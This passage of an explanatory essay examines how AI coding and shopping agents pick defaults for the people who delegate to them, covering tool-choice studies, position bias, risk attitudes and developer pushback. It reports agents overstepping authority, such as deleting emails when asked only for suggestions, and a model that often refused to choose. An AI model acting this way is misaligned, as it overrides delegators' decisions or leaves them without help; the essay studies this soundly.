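| Database library, Next.js app | Prisma 79% | Drizzle 60% | Drizzle 100% |
| Running background jobs, FastAPI app | Celery 100% | FastAPI's built-in tool 38% | FastAPI's built-in tool 44% |
| Storing results for reuse, FastAPI app | Redis 93% | Redis 46% | Custom code 50% |
| Payments, Next.js app | Stripe 100% | Stripe 100% | Stripe 100% |
| Testing, FastAPI app | pytest 100% | pytest 100% | pytest 100% |

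All three models were available to delegators in February 2026, when the study came out. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had different favourite database libraries for a new Next.js app, so if most developers preferred one library that month, the two models can't both have matched them. Ong and Vikati report that the three models shared a favourite in 18 of 20 categories, but this understates the differences, because their results for the Next.js app list six categories in which the models had different favourites.

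The study is best known for the claim that agents "build, not buy". Claude Code wrote its own solution in 252 of the 2,073 responses (12%), across 12 categories. Custom code was the most common choice for feature flags (69%) and logins (48%), and narrowly for real-time updates (21%). In the other categories, the most common choice was an existing tool or a framework's own feature. A later model, Claude Fable 5, also wrote its own system when Amplifying asked it to add feature flags. Its stated reason was that the project had no database or outside services yet.

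Many of the requests asked for a recommendation about what the developer should use. A delegator who just says "add user accounts" may get a different tool, as the mismatch between the older models' advice and their code suggests. Ong and Vikati also warn that their results are not a survey of developers, and that they can't tell whether a model picks a tool for its quality or because it appears often in training text.

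Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes the largest study of tool choice, by a company called Armature. The study covered 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent, and Armature published 5,292 of them. The 1,163 prompts were written in the style of four kinds of developer, from beginners who describe a symptom to engineers at large companies who mention compliance rules. One Gemini model played the developer, and another identified which product the agent had chosen.

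Given the same task, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all chose the same product in 42% of cases. When asked to add a voice feature, Claude Code tended to choose Twilio, Codex chose OpenAI's own service and Cursor chose Vapi.

Part of the difference may come from what the agents read while they work. Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions, Cursor in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%. Agents often chose the email service Postmark over its competitor Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan had "1-day retention". Some developers would care about that limit, but many would never have looked it up.

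These results also suggest that agents don't just choose the name they have seen most. PayPal came up in 139 sessions, but no agent chose it. Agents picked Neon in 66% of database choices, although its competitor Supabase reportedly has three times as many mentions in training data, according to Enterprise DNA. Outsiders can't easily check that figure because AI vendors seldom disclose their training data.

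Both companies have a commercial interest in convincing makers of developer tools that agents' choices are important and open to influence. Armature sells them services that help get agents to choose their products, and Amplifying (2026) sells them measurements and advice. Their studies are company reports rather than peer-reviewed papers. Pinggy gives the number of projects in Armature's study as 75 in one place and 51 in another. Twist's team, mostly university researchers with colleagues from GitHub and the telecoms company BT, released its code and data so that others can check the results.

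### The same request in a shop

Shopping agents offer a cleaner test, because researchers can control everything the agent sees. In one set of experiments, researchers gave agents a generic request to buy a product, such as a mousepad, from a mock shopping site with eight options, and shuffled the products' positions at random over many trials. The agents often chose mainly a few products and never chose others, but the products chosen most often differed between models and could change when a model was updated.

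The researchers then varied prices, ratings and badges at random to measure what caused each choice. The first two rows of the table below show how likely an agent was to choose a product that it would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time. The last row shows how much more a seller could charge without losing sales if a product was in the top row of the page instead of the second.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
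|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Raising the rating by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Moving from the second row to the top | 113% higher price | 91% higher price | 17% higher price |

All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as most shoppers do, and their sensitivity to price was roughly in line with estimates for people. People are also more likely to buy products that appear near the top. But one model would pay double for a product in the top row and another only 17% more, so they can't both match the average shopper. The experiments had no human shoppers for comparison, so we can't tell which model came closest. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much, so a delegator can't easily correct this default with an instruction. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have different biases.

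### What disagreement between models proves

Two agents that choose differently can't both match the majority, so the rate at which agents disagree puts an upper limit on how often they match it, even without a survey of what people want. In Armature's figures, all three agents agree in 42% of cases. If every case has a majority choice, all three could match it in those cases, but at most two could in the other 58%. The average agent therefore matches the majority in at most 42% + ⅔ × 58%, or about 81%, of cases. If all three choose different products whenever they disagree, the limit is about 61%.

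Some of that disagreement is random. When Ong and Vikati gave the same Claude model the same request three times, it made the same choice every time in 73% of cases. This is well above 42%, so differences between agents probably matter too, although the two studies used different tasks. Randomness is no better for the delegator than a systematic difference, because an agent that chooses Prisma on one run and Drizzle on the next can't be following the majority both times.

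The argument for a shared default is weaker where no majority exists. In Ong's comparison, the most common choice for scheduling tasks accounted for only 23% of either agent's picks. If developers are equally divided, two agents can choose differently and each satisfy about as many of them as any single default could, so a shared default offers little beyond consistency.

Agents can also appear to agree more than they do. Ong found that Codex and Claude Code shared a favourite in seven categories, but in six of them the favourite was custom code. Two agents that each write their own feature-flag system agree only on not using an existing product, and the systems may be very different.

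Models can also share a bias. Khan and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in a similar order, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same web text. This could also explain why all eight models in the older study overused NumPy.

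A direct test would give the same requests to a representative group of developers and compare their choices with the agents'. The developers would need to be starting a similar project now, because counting the tools in existing apps would favour those that people chose years ago and never had a reason to replace.

### Where defaults probably match common practice

Defaults look most reliable where one tool has become the standard. Claude Code chose Stripe in 91% of the payment responses with an identifiable tool, and Stripe accounted for nine out of ten payment choices in Armature's study. All eight of the older models used the libraries Requests and BeautifulSoup every time they wrote a program to collect data from web pages. A delegator who leaves such a choice open will probably get what most developers would have used. This fits the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that models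 usually meet unstated requirements about format, which nearly everyone shares.

Models can also adjust to the relevant group when the request makes clear which group that is. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, models favoured the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine, but in 19% when they were about computer vision. Amplifying found that coding agents chose different tools when it asked the same questions in Chinese instead of English. The agents could have been following what Chinese-speaking developers use, or their Chinese training text could simply mention different products. Either way, the adjustment could be wrong for a Chinese-speaking developer on a mostly English-speaking team.

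An agent could estimate how settled a default is by checking whether rewording the request changes its choice. In the study by Ong and Vikati, all five phrasings led to the same favourite for payments and deployment, but at most two led to the same favourite for background jobs and file storage. When the choice changes with the wording, the agent has good reason to ask the delegator. A consistent choice doesn't show that most people share it, since a model can consistently make an unpopular one. Claude Code has a habit of writing its own login code for FastAPI apps, which most developers of those apps may share or which may be Claude's alone.

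## How far individual delegators differ from the average

Even if an agent's default is always the majority choice, it can give most delegators something they wouldn't have chosen, because a task contains many open choices and few people agree with the majority on all of them. If 80% of developers agree with the majority on each of five independent choices, about 33% (0.8⁵) agree with it on all five.

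In practice the choices are often related. A developer who avoids added packages for hashing may also avoid them for sending email. The share of people who are typical on all five choices can range from 80%, if the same 20% dissent every time, to zero, if a different 20% dissent on each choice.

A survey gives a rough idea of where developers fall between these extremes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between one developer's ratings for any two activities. Preferences on unrelated choices, such as a hashing method and the tone of error messages, are probably less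 correlated, because the survey's ratings were all about autonomy and some people may give higher ratings regardless of the activity.

A simple way to model a correlation of 0.28 is to assume that 28% of people are typical on every choice or on none, while the rest make each choice independently. The table shows the share of people who are typical on every choice.

| Number of choices | Independent choices | Correlation of 0.28 | Perfect correlation |
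|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 46% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 23% | 80% |

Correlation between choices concentrates mismatches in fewer people, though the average is still one per person for five choices. It also makes each correction more informative. Once the agent learns that a developer is atypical on one choice, the chance that they are atypical on another is 42% with a correlation of 0.28, compared with 20% if choices are independent.

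Defenders of shared defaults can point out that the burden depends on the average number of mismatches, which is one per delegator. If each mismatch takes three minutes to fix, delegators spend an average of three minutes on fixes, however few of them are typical on all five defaults. The 33% figure is therefore a weak objection to setting each default by majority, but a stronger one to projection, because an agent that assumes its delegator is the typical developer will get at least one preference wrong for most delegators.

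### Individual rankings of chatbots

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) tested how well an average describes individuals. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own question and vote for one. From a public set of votes by 13,383 users on 20 models, the researchers kept the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models separately for each user and calculated the correlation between each personal ranking and the ranking from everyone's votes. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

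They ranked the models with Elo and Bradley-Terry. Elo, a rating system from chess, starts every model at the same rating and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote. Bradley-Terry uses all of a user's votes together to find the model strengths that make those votes most likely.

| Result across the 115 users | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the overall ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
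| Range | −0.32 to 0.90 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Users whose own correlation was statistically significant | 42.6% | 9.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users. They think Bradley-Terry detects individual preferences that Elo hides. But both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the methods rather than people's tastes. Bradley-Terry is unreliable when there are few votes. It can rank a model that won its only comparison above one that won five out of six, whereas Elo would normally rank the second model higher.

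Users averaged 59 queries each, which gives only about six comparisons per model, and a user with the minimum of 25 votes saw each model two or three times. A model that a user likes as much as its rivals would win two or fewer of six comparisons about a third of the time. If everybody had identical tastes and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, win rates from six comparisons would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true ones. Under those assumptions, chance accounts for much of the gap between 0.43 and 1, though probably not all of it.

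A better test would split each user's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If the two rankings match each other more closely than they match the overall ranking, the user has stable preferences that differ from the average. The main analysis doesn't include this comparison.

What people asked and how they wrote did help to predict their rankings. Their topics ranged from mostly history and government to almost everything, and their writing from formal sentences to fragments. The researchers trained a program on these features for 97 users and tested it on the other 18. Compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone, it reduced the error by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley-Terry scores. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the researchers also used the 18 test users to choose the program's design. Topic may also matter because some models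 know more history, not because people who ask about history have different tastes. An agent can respond to that difference by reading the task, without a profile of the delegator.

### Variation among people and among models

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers vary much less than people's preferences. An agent that generates several answers to judge how much people differ could therefore underestimate the differences. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express opposing values or a balance between them. For instance, a reply to someone in mourning might appeal to faith or leave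 it out.

Researchers scored the answers people picked on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from economic and physical security to self-expression. They then had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell at the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales.

The comparison may exaggerate the contrast, because people chose from deliberately varied answers while the models wrote freely. Each person's score on a scale also came from only about seven choices, so some of the spread among people is chance. But the researchers also found that the models could write the missing kinds of answer and seldom did so by default. In sets of four answers from one model, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the researchers told the model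 to write four answers with diverse values.

An agent that uses the variation in its own repeated answers to estimate how much people differ will therefore tend to underestimate it. This makes *t*² too small in the weighting formula, so the agent gives too little weight to what its delegator shows it. Asking the model for deliberately different options works better for finding out what a delegator might want, although it doesn't show how many people want each one.

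The same scales are also relevant to the five-choices calculation. They are the main dimensions along which people's answers to the World Values Survey vary, so one answer helps to predict others. If developers' preferences have a similar structure, an agent could learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions.

### What developers accept from their tools

Developers differ widely in how they use coding agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing, while 12% supervised them closely. For planning, 34% gave high autonomy, including 13% who let the agent work independently. Respondents came from LinkedIn and the research platform Prolific and described their own habits, so the exact shares may not hold for developers in general.

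In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied records of about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company received as they typed. Developers could accept each suggestion with a single key. The best predictors of acceptance included how often the developer, and others on the same project, had accepted earlier suggestions. A suggestion's length and its similarity to the code before it made no significant difference. A program that used 12 predictors was correct for 92% of decisions in a test with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections.

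This shows that developers differ in how readily they accept suggestions, which doesn't necessarily mean they want different things. Two developers may want identical code, but one accepts a rough version and edits it while the other rejects it and writes the code by hand. The researchers note that the best predictor of acceptance would be whether a suggestion matches what the developer intends to write, which can't be determined from the logs in advance. Short completions are also easier to judge than an agent's changes to twenty files.

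The reflexive approval that one Aporia user admitted to seems common with agents. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, such as running privileged commands or using outside services, without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did.

### Delegators with no settled preference

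Some of the variation described so far may not reflect preferences. A developer who has never thought about password hashing may pick scrypt in a survey because somebody asked, and bcrypt a week later. If so, preferences look more varied than they are, and this developer loses nothing by getting the default. If half of the 20% who would depart from each typical choice don't mind getting it, the share of people for whom all five defaults are good enough rises from 33% to 59%.

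Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make this argument about the people whose ratings developers use to train models. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people asked the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. They distinguish people who have no attitude but answer anyway from people who construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

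They looked for both in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The median rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on 56% of the pairs of near-identical exchanges they rated. Across all raters' pairs combined, the share was only 20%, so raters with many pairs must have been much more consistent. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other. People seem to have fairly stable views about many things, and a shift of 15 points often wouldn't change which of two options they prefer.

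The argument also applies less well when a choice has consequences that the delegator will care about later. A developer may have no view on limiting login attempts but still be furious when somebody guesses a customer's password. By contrast, the developer may never have a reason to care whether the app hashes passwords with bcrypt or scrypt.

### Why acceptance is weak evidence

A delegator who keeps a default may agree with it, not mind it, or not have noticed the choice. Others keep it for the reasons Sunstein gives. These broadly match the reasons listed in Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* (endorsement, ease and endowment), but they apply to people who know they have a choice.

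People can fail to notice when they get something other than what they chose, even moments after choosing it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers in each of 20 comparisons. For four of the comparisons, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as their choice and asked them to explain why they preferred it. In 91% of the 200 swaps, they didn't point out the error. Some gave reasons that applied only to the answer they had rejected.

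Developers would probably notice more in an app they know well, because the answers in this experiment were short texts that participants had no stake in. The measure was also strict, since participants who criticised the swapped answer without saying it wasn't theirs counted as not having noticed. Forty percent of participants showed some sign of awareness during or after the experiment.

By Bayes' rule, an agent learns little from a delegator's failure to object. Suppose a default suits 80% of delegators, who all accept it, and the other 20% object only when they notice it. If they notice half the time, an acceptance raises the probability that the default suits this delegator from 80% to 89%. If they notice 9% of the time, as in the experiment, it rises only to 81%. Ten acceptances would raise it to 91%, but only if the delegator had a new chance to notice each time. A developer who never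 opens the login code has no chance to notice the default, so the agent learns nothing from that developer's acceptances, however many there are.

### Telling indifference from an unnoticed mismatch

Sunstein's test, which compares opt-out rates under different defaults, is more informative if a third group has to choose. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports an organ donation study with this design. Donation rates were 82% when donation was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when people had to choose.

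Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume that making an option the default never makes anyone less likely to choose it, so anyone who rejects a default must prefer the alternative. In the donation study, 18% refused when donation was the default and 42% donated when it wasn't, so the other 40% would have accepted either default. Among the 60% with a firm preference, 70% wanted to donate, but that share may not hold for the people who follow defaults. When people had to choose, 79% donated, which is 37 percentage points more than the 42% who would donate under either default. If the groups were comparable, over 90% of the default-followers would have donated when made to choose, so their acceptance of the no-donation default was poor evidence that they agreed with it.

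A vendor's test of bcrypt against scrypt would describe groups of developers in this way, but it wouldn't show whether a particular developer was indifferent to the choice or hadn't noticed it. To find out, the agent could point out the choice after the developer accepts the work, offer to switch with no extra work for the developer, and include "I don't mind" as an answer. It could later repeat the question with different wording and the options in a different order. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend these checks for raters.

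| Why the developer accepted | When the agent points out the choice | When it asks again later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Keeps the default | Keeps it again |
| Unnoticed mismatch | Switches | Picks the same alternative |
| Indifference | Doesn't mind, or picks either | Answer may change with the wording or order |

Consistent answers can still mislead if people understand the question differently. Two developers may both consistently say they want "small changes", while one means few files and the other means few lines. An agent can reduce this risk by showing actual code for each option.

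A vendor could also measure how often developers notice choices they don't want. Volunteers would state their preferences on a long list of harmless choices, and weeks later the agent would go against a few of them at random. The share of these changes that volunteers objected to would show how strongly silence suggests agreement for each kind of choice. Developers might catch nearly every unwanted naming style but hardly any unwanted hashing method. Without such figures, an agent that has used bcrypt ten times and received no complaints should record only those facts, not that the developer prefers bcrypt.

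## How agents guess a delegator's tolerance for risk

A wrong guess about risk, unlike most wrong guesses about taste, can do permanent harm and stay hidden until it does. A developer who wanted a backup may not find out that the agent didn't make one until a migration (a change to a database's structure) has destroyed the accounts table. A wrong guess about risk also looks right most of the time. If 2% of migrations fail, an agent that never makes backups has an 82% chance of completing ten in a row without trouble, and an agent that learns from past tasks might count all ten as approval.

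Many ordinary tasks require such guesses. An agent may have to decide whether to skip slow tests before a release, or to widen a program's permissions because narrower ones caused an error. An agent that manages savings has to decide how much to put into shares. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never ruled out.

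A person who seems to tolerate a risk may instead be protected from its consequences. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) distinguishes the risk that investors are willing to take from the risk they are able to take. Similarly, a developer who never asks for backups may accept the risk of losing data, or may have a hosting company that copies the database every night. The agent can often check whether those copies exist, but it has to infer whether the developer accepts the risk.

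### Models' own attitudes to risk

If a request doesn't mention risk, the agent may use its model's own attitude to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured these attitudes with a method from experiments on people. In one test, they offered models a choice between a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They repeated each choice 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it is indifferent between the two options. A risk-neutral model, which considers only the average payoff, switches to the sure amount at about 10 tokens, and a risk-averse model switches at a lower amount.

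The certainty equivalents of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens (GPT-4.1) to 9.29 (GPT-5.1) and 9.49 (GPT-5.6), which the researchers count as perfectly risk neutral. To test whether current models' attitudes were stable, they reworded the choice in 37 ways and tried 31 extra sentences, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. After excluding the most divergent fifth of results, they found that these changes moved the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by less than 0.01 tokens, and that of Claude Opus 5 by about 0.9 tokens. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent also differed by 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

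Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they more often just calculate the average payoff. The stakes and legal constraints, for example, had surprisingly little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. Such an agent is predictable, but not necessarily a good substitute for its delegator. A risk-neutral agent would turn down a sure $9,000 for an even chance of $20,000 or nothing, but many people would prefer the $9,000.

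Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found more caution when they asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave only each portfolio's expected return, *μ*, and its standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how widely the return varies. The researchers assumed that a model values a portfolio at

*μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²),

with both figures in percent, and estimated *β*, the model's aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, but the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose a saver can have an expected return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The formula favours the safer portfolio if *β* is above roughly 0.0046. GPT-4o, with an estimate of 0.007, would therefore usually choose the safer one, and GPT-4o mini, with 0.004, the riskier one. The saver's own attitude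 plays no part in either choice.

Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals changed how strongly the models preferred one original to the other.

The two studies probably disagree about caution partly because Buchanan and Foster tested mostly older models and made each one answer without reasoning first. The word "portfolio" may also prompt the caution common in financial advice. Neither study tested a choice like the backup decision, which involves a small chance of a large loss. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what an agent does in a real task.

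### Deciding for a described person

A description of the delegator can shift a model's risk tolerance far from its default. Cho and colleagues gave three models from 2024 a broker's questionnaire for new investors, 100 times each. When told only to imagine being an investor, the models had average risk scores of 24.7 (GPT-4o), 20.0 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 19.7 (Llama 3.1). Calling the investor "risk-averse" lowered the scores to around 10, and "risk-seeking" raised them to between 34 and 39.

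Descriptions that didn't mention risk also had large effects. GPT-4o's score was 13.2 for a person of below-average wealth and 29.6 for one of above-average wealth. Wealth affects how much a person can afford to lose, but a rich delegator may still hate losing money, so an agent that infers willingness to take risks from wealth may get it wrong.

When a description does state a risk tolerance, a model may give too little weight to the rest of it. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models choose portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, whose profiles included age, income and investment horizon. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the weight in predicting the portfolio, and income for very little. The largest GPT-5.4 model used more of the profile. No single portfolio is correct for a given client, but one who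 claims to be "aggressive" and needs the money next year shouldn't get the same advice as one who is saving for retirement.

A strong description can also make an agent exaggerate a person's attitude to risk. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) used a game in which players choose one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offer larger rewards but carry a greater risk of attack by a predator. People chose location 4.9 on average. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 4.3 without a description, 3.1 when described as risk-averse and 7.2 when described as risk-loving. If people's choices follow a bell curve, about 95% of them are more cautious than 7.2. The predator caught the risk-loving agents in 58% of rounds and people in 33%. The researchers deliberately picked descriptions that were far apart, so the results show how far a description can shift one model's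 choices but not how much a typical user's description would.

These studies used invented people, so they can't show whether an agent would choose what a real person wants. Ellis and Huang tested this with 267 Americans. Each participant chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them, and later chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices when given the person's earlier choices and 71% when given the instructions. Two of the new pairs were deliberately easy, so predicting those choices required little knowledge of the individual.

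Just two earlier choices helped the model as much as the instructions people wrote. Instructions that an AI wrote from the same lottery task worked about as well as the choices, which suggests that people find their attitude to risk hard to describe. An agent about to book a flight could therefore learn more from asking "Would you pay $80 extra to be able to cancel?" than from asking how much risk the traveller likes. Choices between lotteries may be a poor guide to the risks someone would accept with a flight, though, and a worse one with a database. An agent that applies a person's attitude to risk in one domain to another can make a new mistake, which memory can then spread to its tool settings.

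Hsee and Weber (1997) and Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) found that people also misjudge others' tolerance for risk, expecting others to be closer to risk neutral than they are themselves. A current model that used its own near-neutral attitude as its guess would err in the same direction, taking too many risks for cautious delegators and too few for bold ones. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two older models used to predict survey respondents' choices both overestimated their risk aversion, and that the predictions were further off in Chinese than in English.

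According to *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the proportion of savings that a language model recommends putting into shares during working life is similar to the average that retirement savers choose.

### How much delegators differ

In the predator game, people's average locations had a standard deviation of 1.4, so roughly two-thirds of them had averages between 3.6 and 6.3. Okada and colleagues also estimated each player's underlying risk preference, which varied a little over half as much among copies of Llama as among people. Repeated runs of one model therefore understate the variation among people in this game too.

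Developers' approval settings seem to offer more direct evidence of what they will tolerate, but developers may choose the same setting for different reasons. The survey by Wu and colleagues found wide differences in how much autonomy developers give their agents. A developer who lets an agent run commands without confirmation may be working on a disposable copy of the project, be tired of the prompts, or trust that agent only with tests. An agent that treats the setting as evidence of a general tolerance for risk may skip a backup for a developer who turned off confirmations only because the last project already had one.

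Turning off confirmations doesn't give an agent unlimited permission. A delegator may be relaxed about how the agent does a task and still object if it does something they never asked for.

### Acting beyond the authority given

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within what a delegator has authorised. In one example, a person asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent makes the list, but also archives several threads and deletes some messages. These all turn out to be unimportant, so no information is lost, but the agent has made decisions the person had kept for herself.

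The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and built 286 tasks from them. Each task specifies the request, what counts as completing it and which actions are out of bounds. The test environment doesn't block those actions, but every task can be completed without them. Agents can ask a simulated delegator questions, but the answers don't expand what they are allowed to do. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs.

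Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). The table compares the rates across conditions.

| Comparison | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepping would cause direct harm, or would not | 17.9% | 20.8% |
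| Ordinary pressure in the task, or a planted malicious instruction | 23.5% | 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the delegator before finishing, or did not | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped less when harm would follow, but the difference in the first row was not statistically significant overall. This is worrying, because we hope agents will take more care when a mistake matters more. In the last row, asking the delegator is associated with less overstepping, and the association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This fits the case for asking, but it doesn't prove that asking prevented the overstepping, because agents chose when to ask. Agents consulted the delegator in only 31.8% of runs.

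The 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work, because all the tasks are based on situations where an agent had already gone wrong. On the other hand, the judges looked only for the actions listed for each task, so they would have missed other kinds of overstepping.

### Whether agents should default to caution

One response to these difficulties is to have agents choose the safer option unless the delegator says otherwise, even if the typical delegator would take the risk. This is easiest to justify for backups. Suppose a backup takes two minutes, a migration has a 1% chance of failing, and rebuilding the data would take ten hours. Skipping the backup would then lose six minutes on average, so even a risk-neutral delegator with no other copy should want one, and the agent doesn't have to guess that person's attitude to risk.

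An agent can also be right to take a precaution that most people don't need, as in Sunstein's example of a minority with more at stake. If 60 of 100 delegators already have a nightly copy, backing up everyone's work takes 200 minutes in total, while skipping the backups loses the other 40 a combined 240 minutes on average.

But caution isn't always so cheap.

| Open choice | If the agent takes too much risk | If the agent is too cautious |
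|---|---|---|
| Backing up before a migration | The delegator may lose the data | The work takes a few minutes longer |
| Running slow tests before a release | A fault may reach customers | The release, including any urgent fix, comes later |
| Widening permissions | An intruder or faulty program can do more damage | Work stops until the delegator responds |
| Buying a refundable fare | The traveller loses the fare if plans change | The traveller pays for flexibility they may never use |
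| Investing savings | The savings may fall just before the saver needs them | The savings may grow far less over decades |

Too much caution, like too much risk, can lead to large losses that are hard to reverse. If a nonrefundable ticket costs $600 and a refundable one $900, the refundable ticket is cheaper on average only if the traveller has more than a one-in-three chance of cancelling. With a 10% chance, the refundable ticket costs an average of $810, or $210 more than the nonrefundable one. The difference is greater for savings. If cash grows by 2% a year and shares by an average of 5%, $10,000 becomes about $18,100 in cash after 30 years and about $43,200 in shares. A saver whose agent kept everything in cash might not notice until retirement, when it is too late to recover the growth.

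The main objection to defaulting to caution is that caution is also a choice made for someone. A founder with one week of money left may reasonably prefer a release tonight with a few faults to a reliable one next month. An agent that runs every test anyway replaces the founder's judgment with its own or its vendor's. This may happen without anyone intending it. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) reports that training earlier models to follow ethical values also made them more cautious in investment decisions, including a choice between an American share fund and government bonds, though investors hadn't asked for that change.

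Caution can also leave the delegator without help. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose in their tests. They suggest that leading models may be moving towards extremes, with some refusing too much and others always choosing by average payoff, whatever the context. Either kind would be a poor match for a delegator with moderate views on risk.

A vendor that wants agents to be cautious only when they are unsure must still decide how unsure they have to be. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, studied this problem for automated yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a message, when no person is available to ask. The system gives the conservative answer unless its score passes a threshold. Simple ways of setting the threshold allowed more errors than intended in about half of the settings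 where the researchers could measure this, compared with 7.8% for a method with statistical guarantees. Stricter control of errors also meant that the system took useful action less often. A reported confidence of 95% therefore doesn't by itself establish that it is safe to proceed.

The argument for caution is stronger when caution keeps the delegator's options open and takes little time or money. A backup takes little time and lets the developer change course later, so an agent should make one without asking. A refundable fare also keeps options open, but it costs more and only the traveller can judge whether it is worth it, so the agent should ask if the difference is large. Keeping the savings in cash for a day while the agent waits for an answer loses very little, but keeping them in cash for 30 years is an investment decision.

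Agents need a stricter rule for changing permissions because other people share the risk. If an agent gives a program access to every customer's records to get past an error, the customers may suffer. The agent should leave the permissions as they are and ask, because the developer's willingness to take the risk doesn't mean the customers have agreed to it.

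## Whether the conversation moves an agent off its default

A delegator who dislikes a default can object while the agent is still working. If a developer types "use scrypt instead" after the agent has added bcrypt, that explicit instruction is much better evidence of what this developer wants than any prior. But the instruction replaces the default only if the agent still follows it later in the session, when it writes the password-reset page and the developer is thinking about something else.

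### How often developers object

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and over 229,000 prompts from more than 700 repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

The researchers divide pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In a correction, the developer supplies missing information or a new direction. In a rejection, the developer refuses or reverts the work without saying what would be better. In a failure report, the developer says that something is broken. In Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

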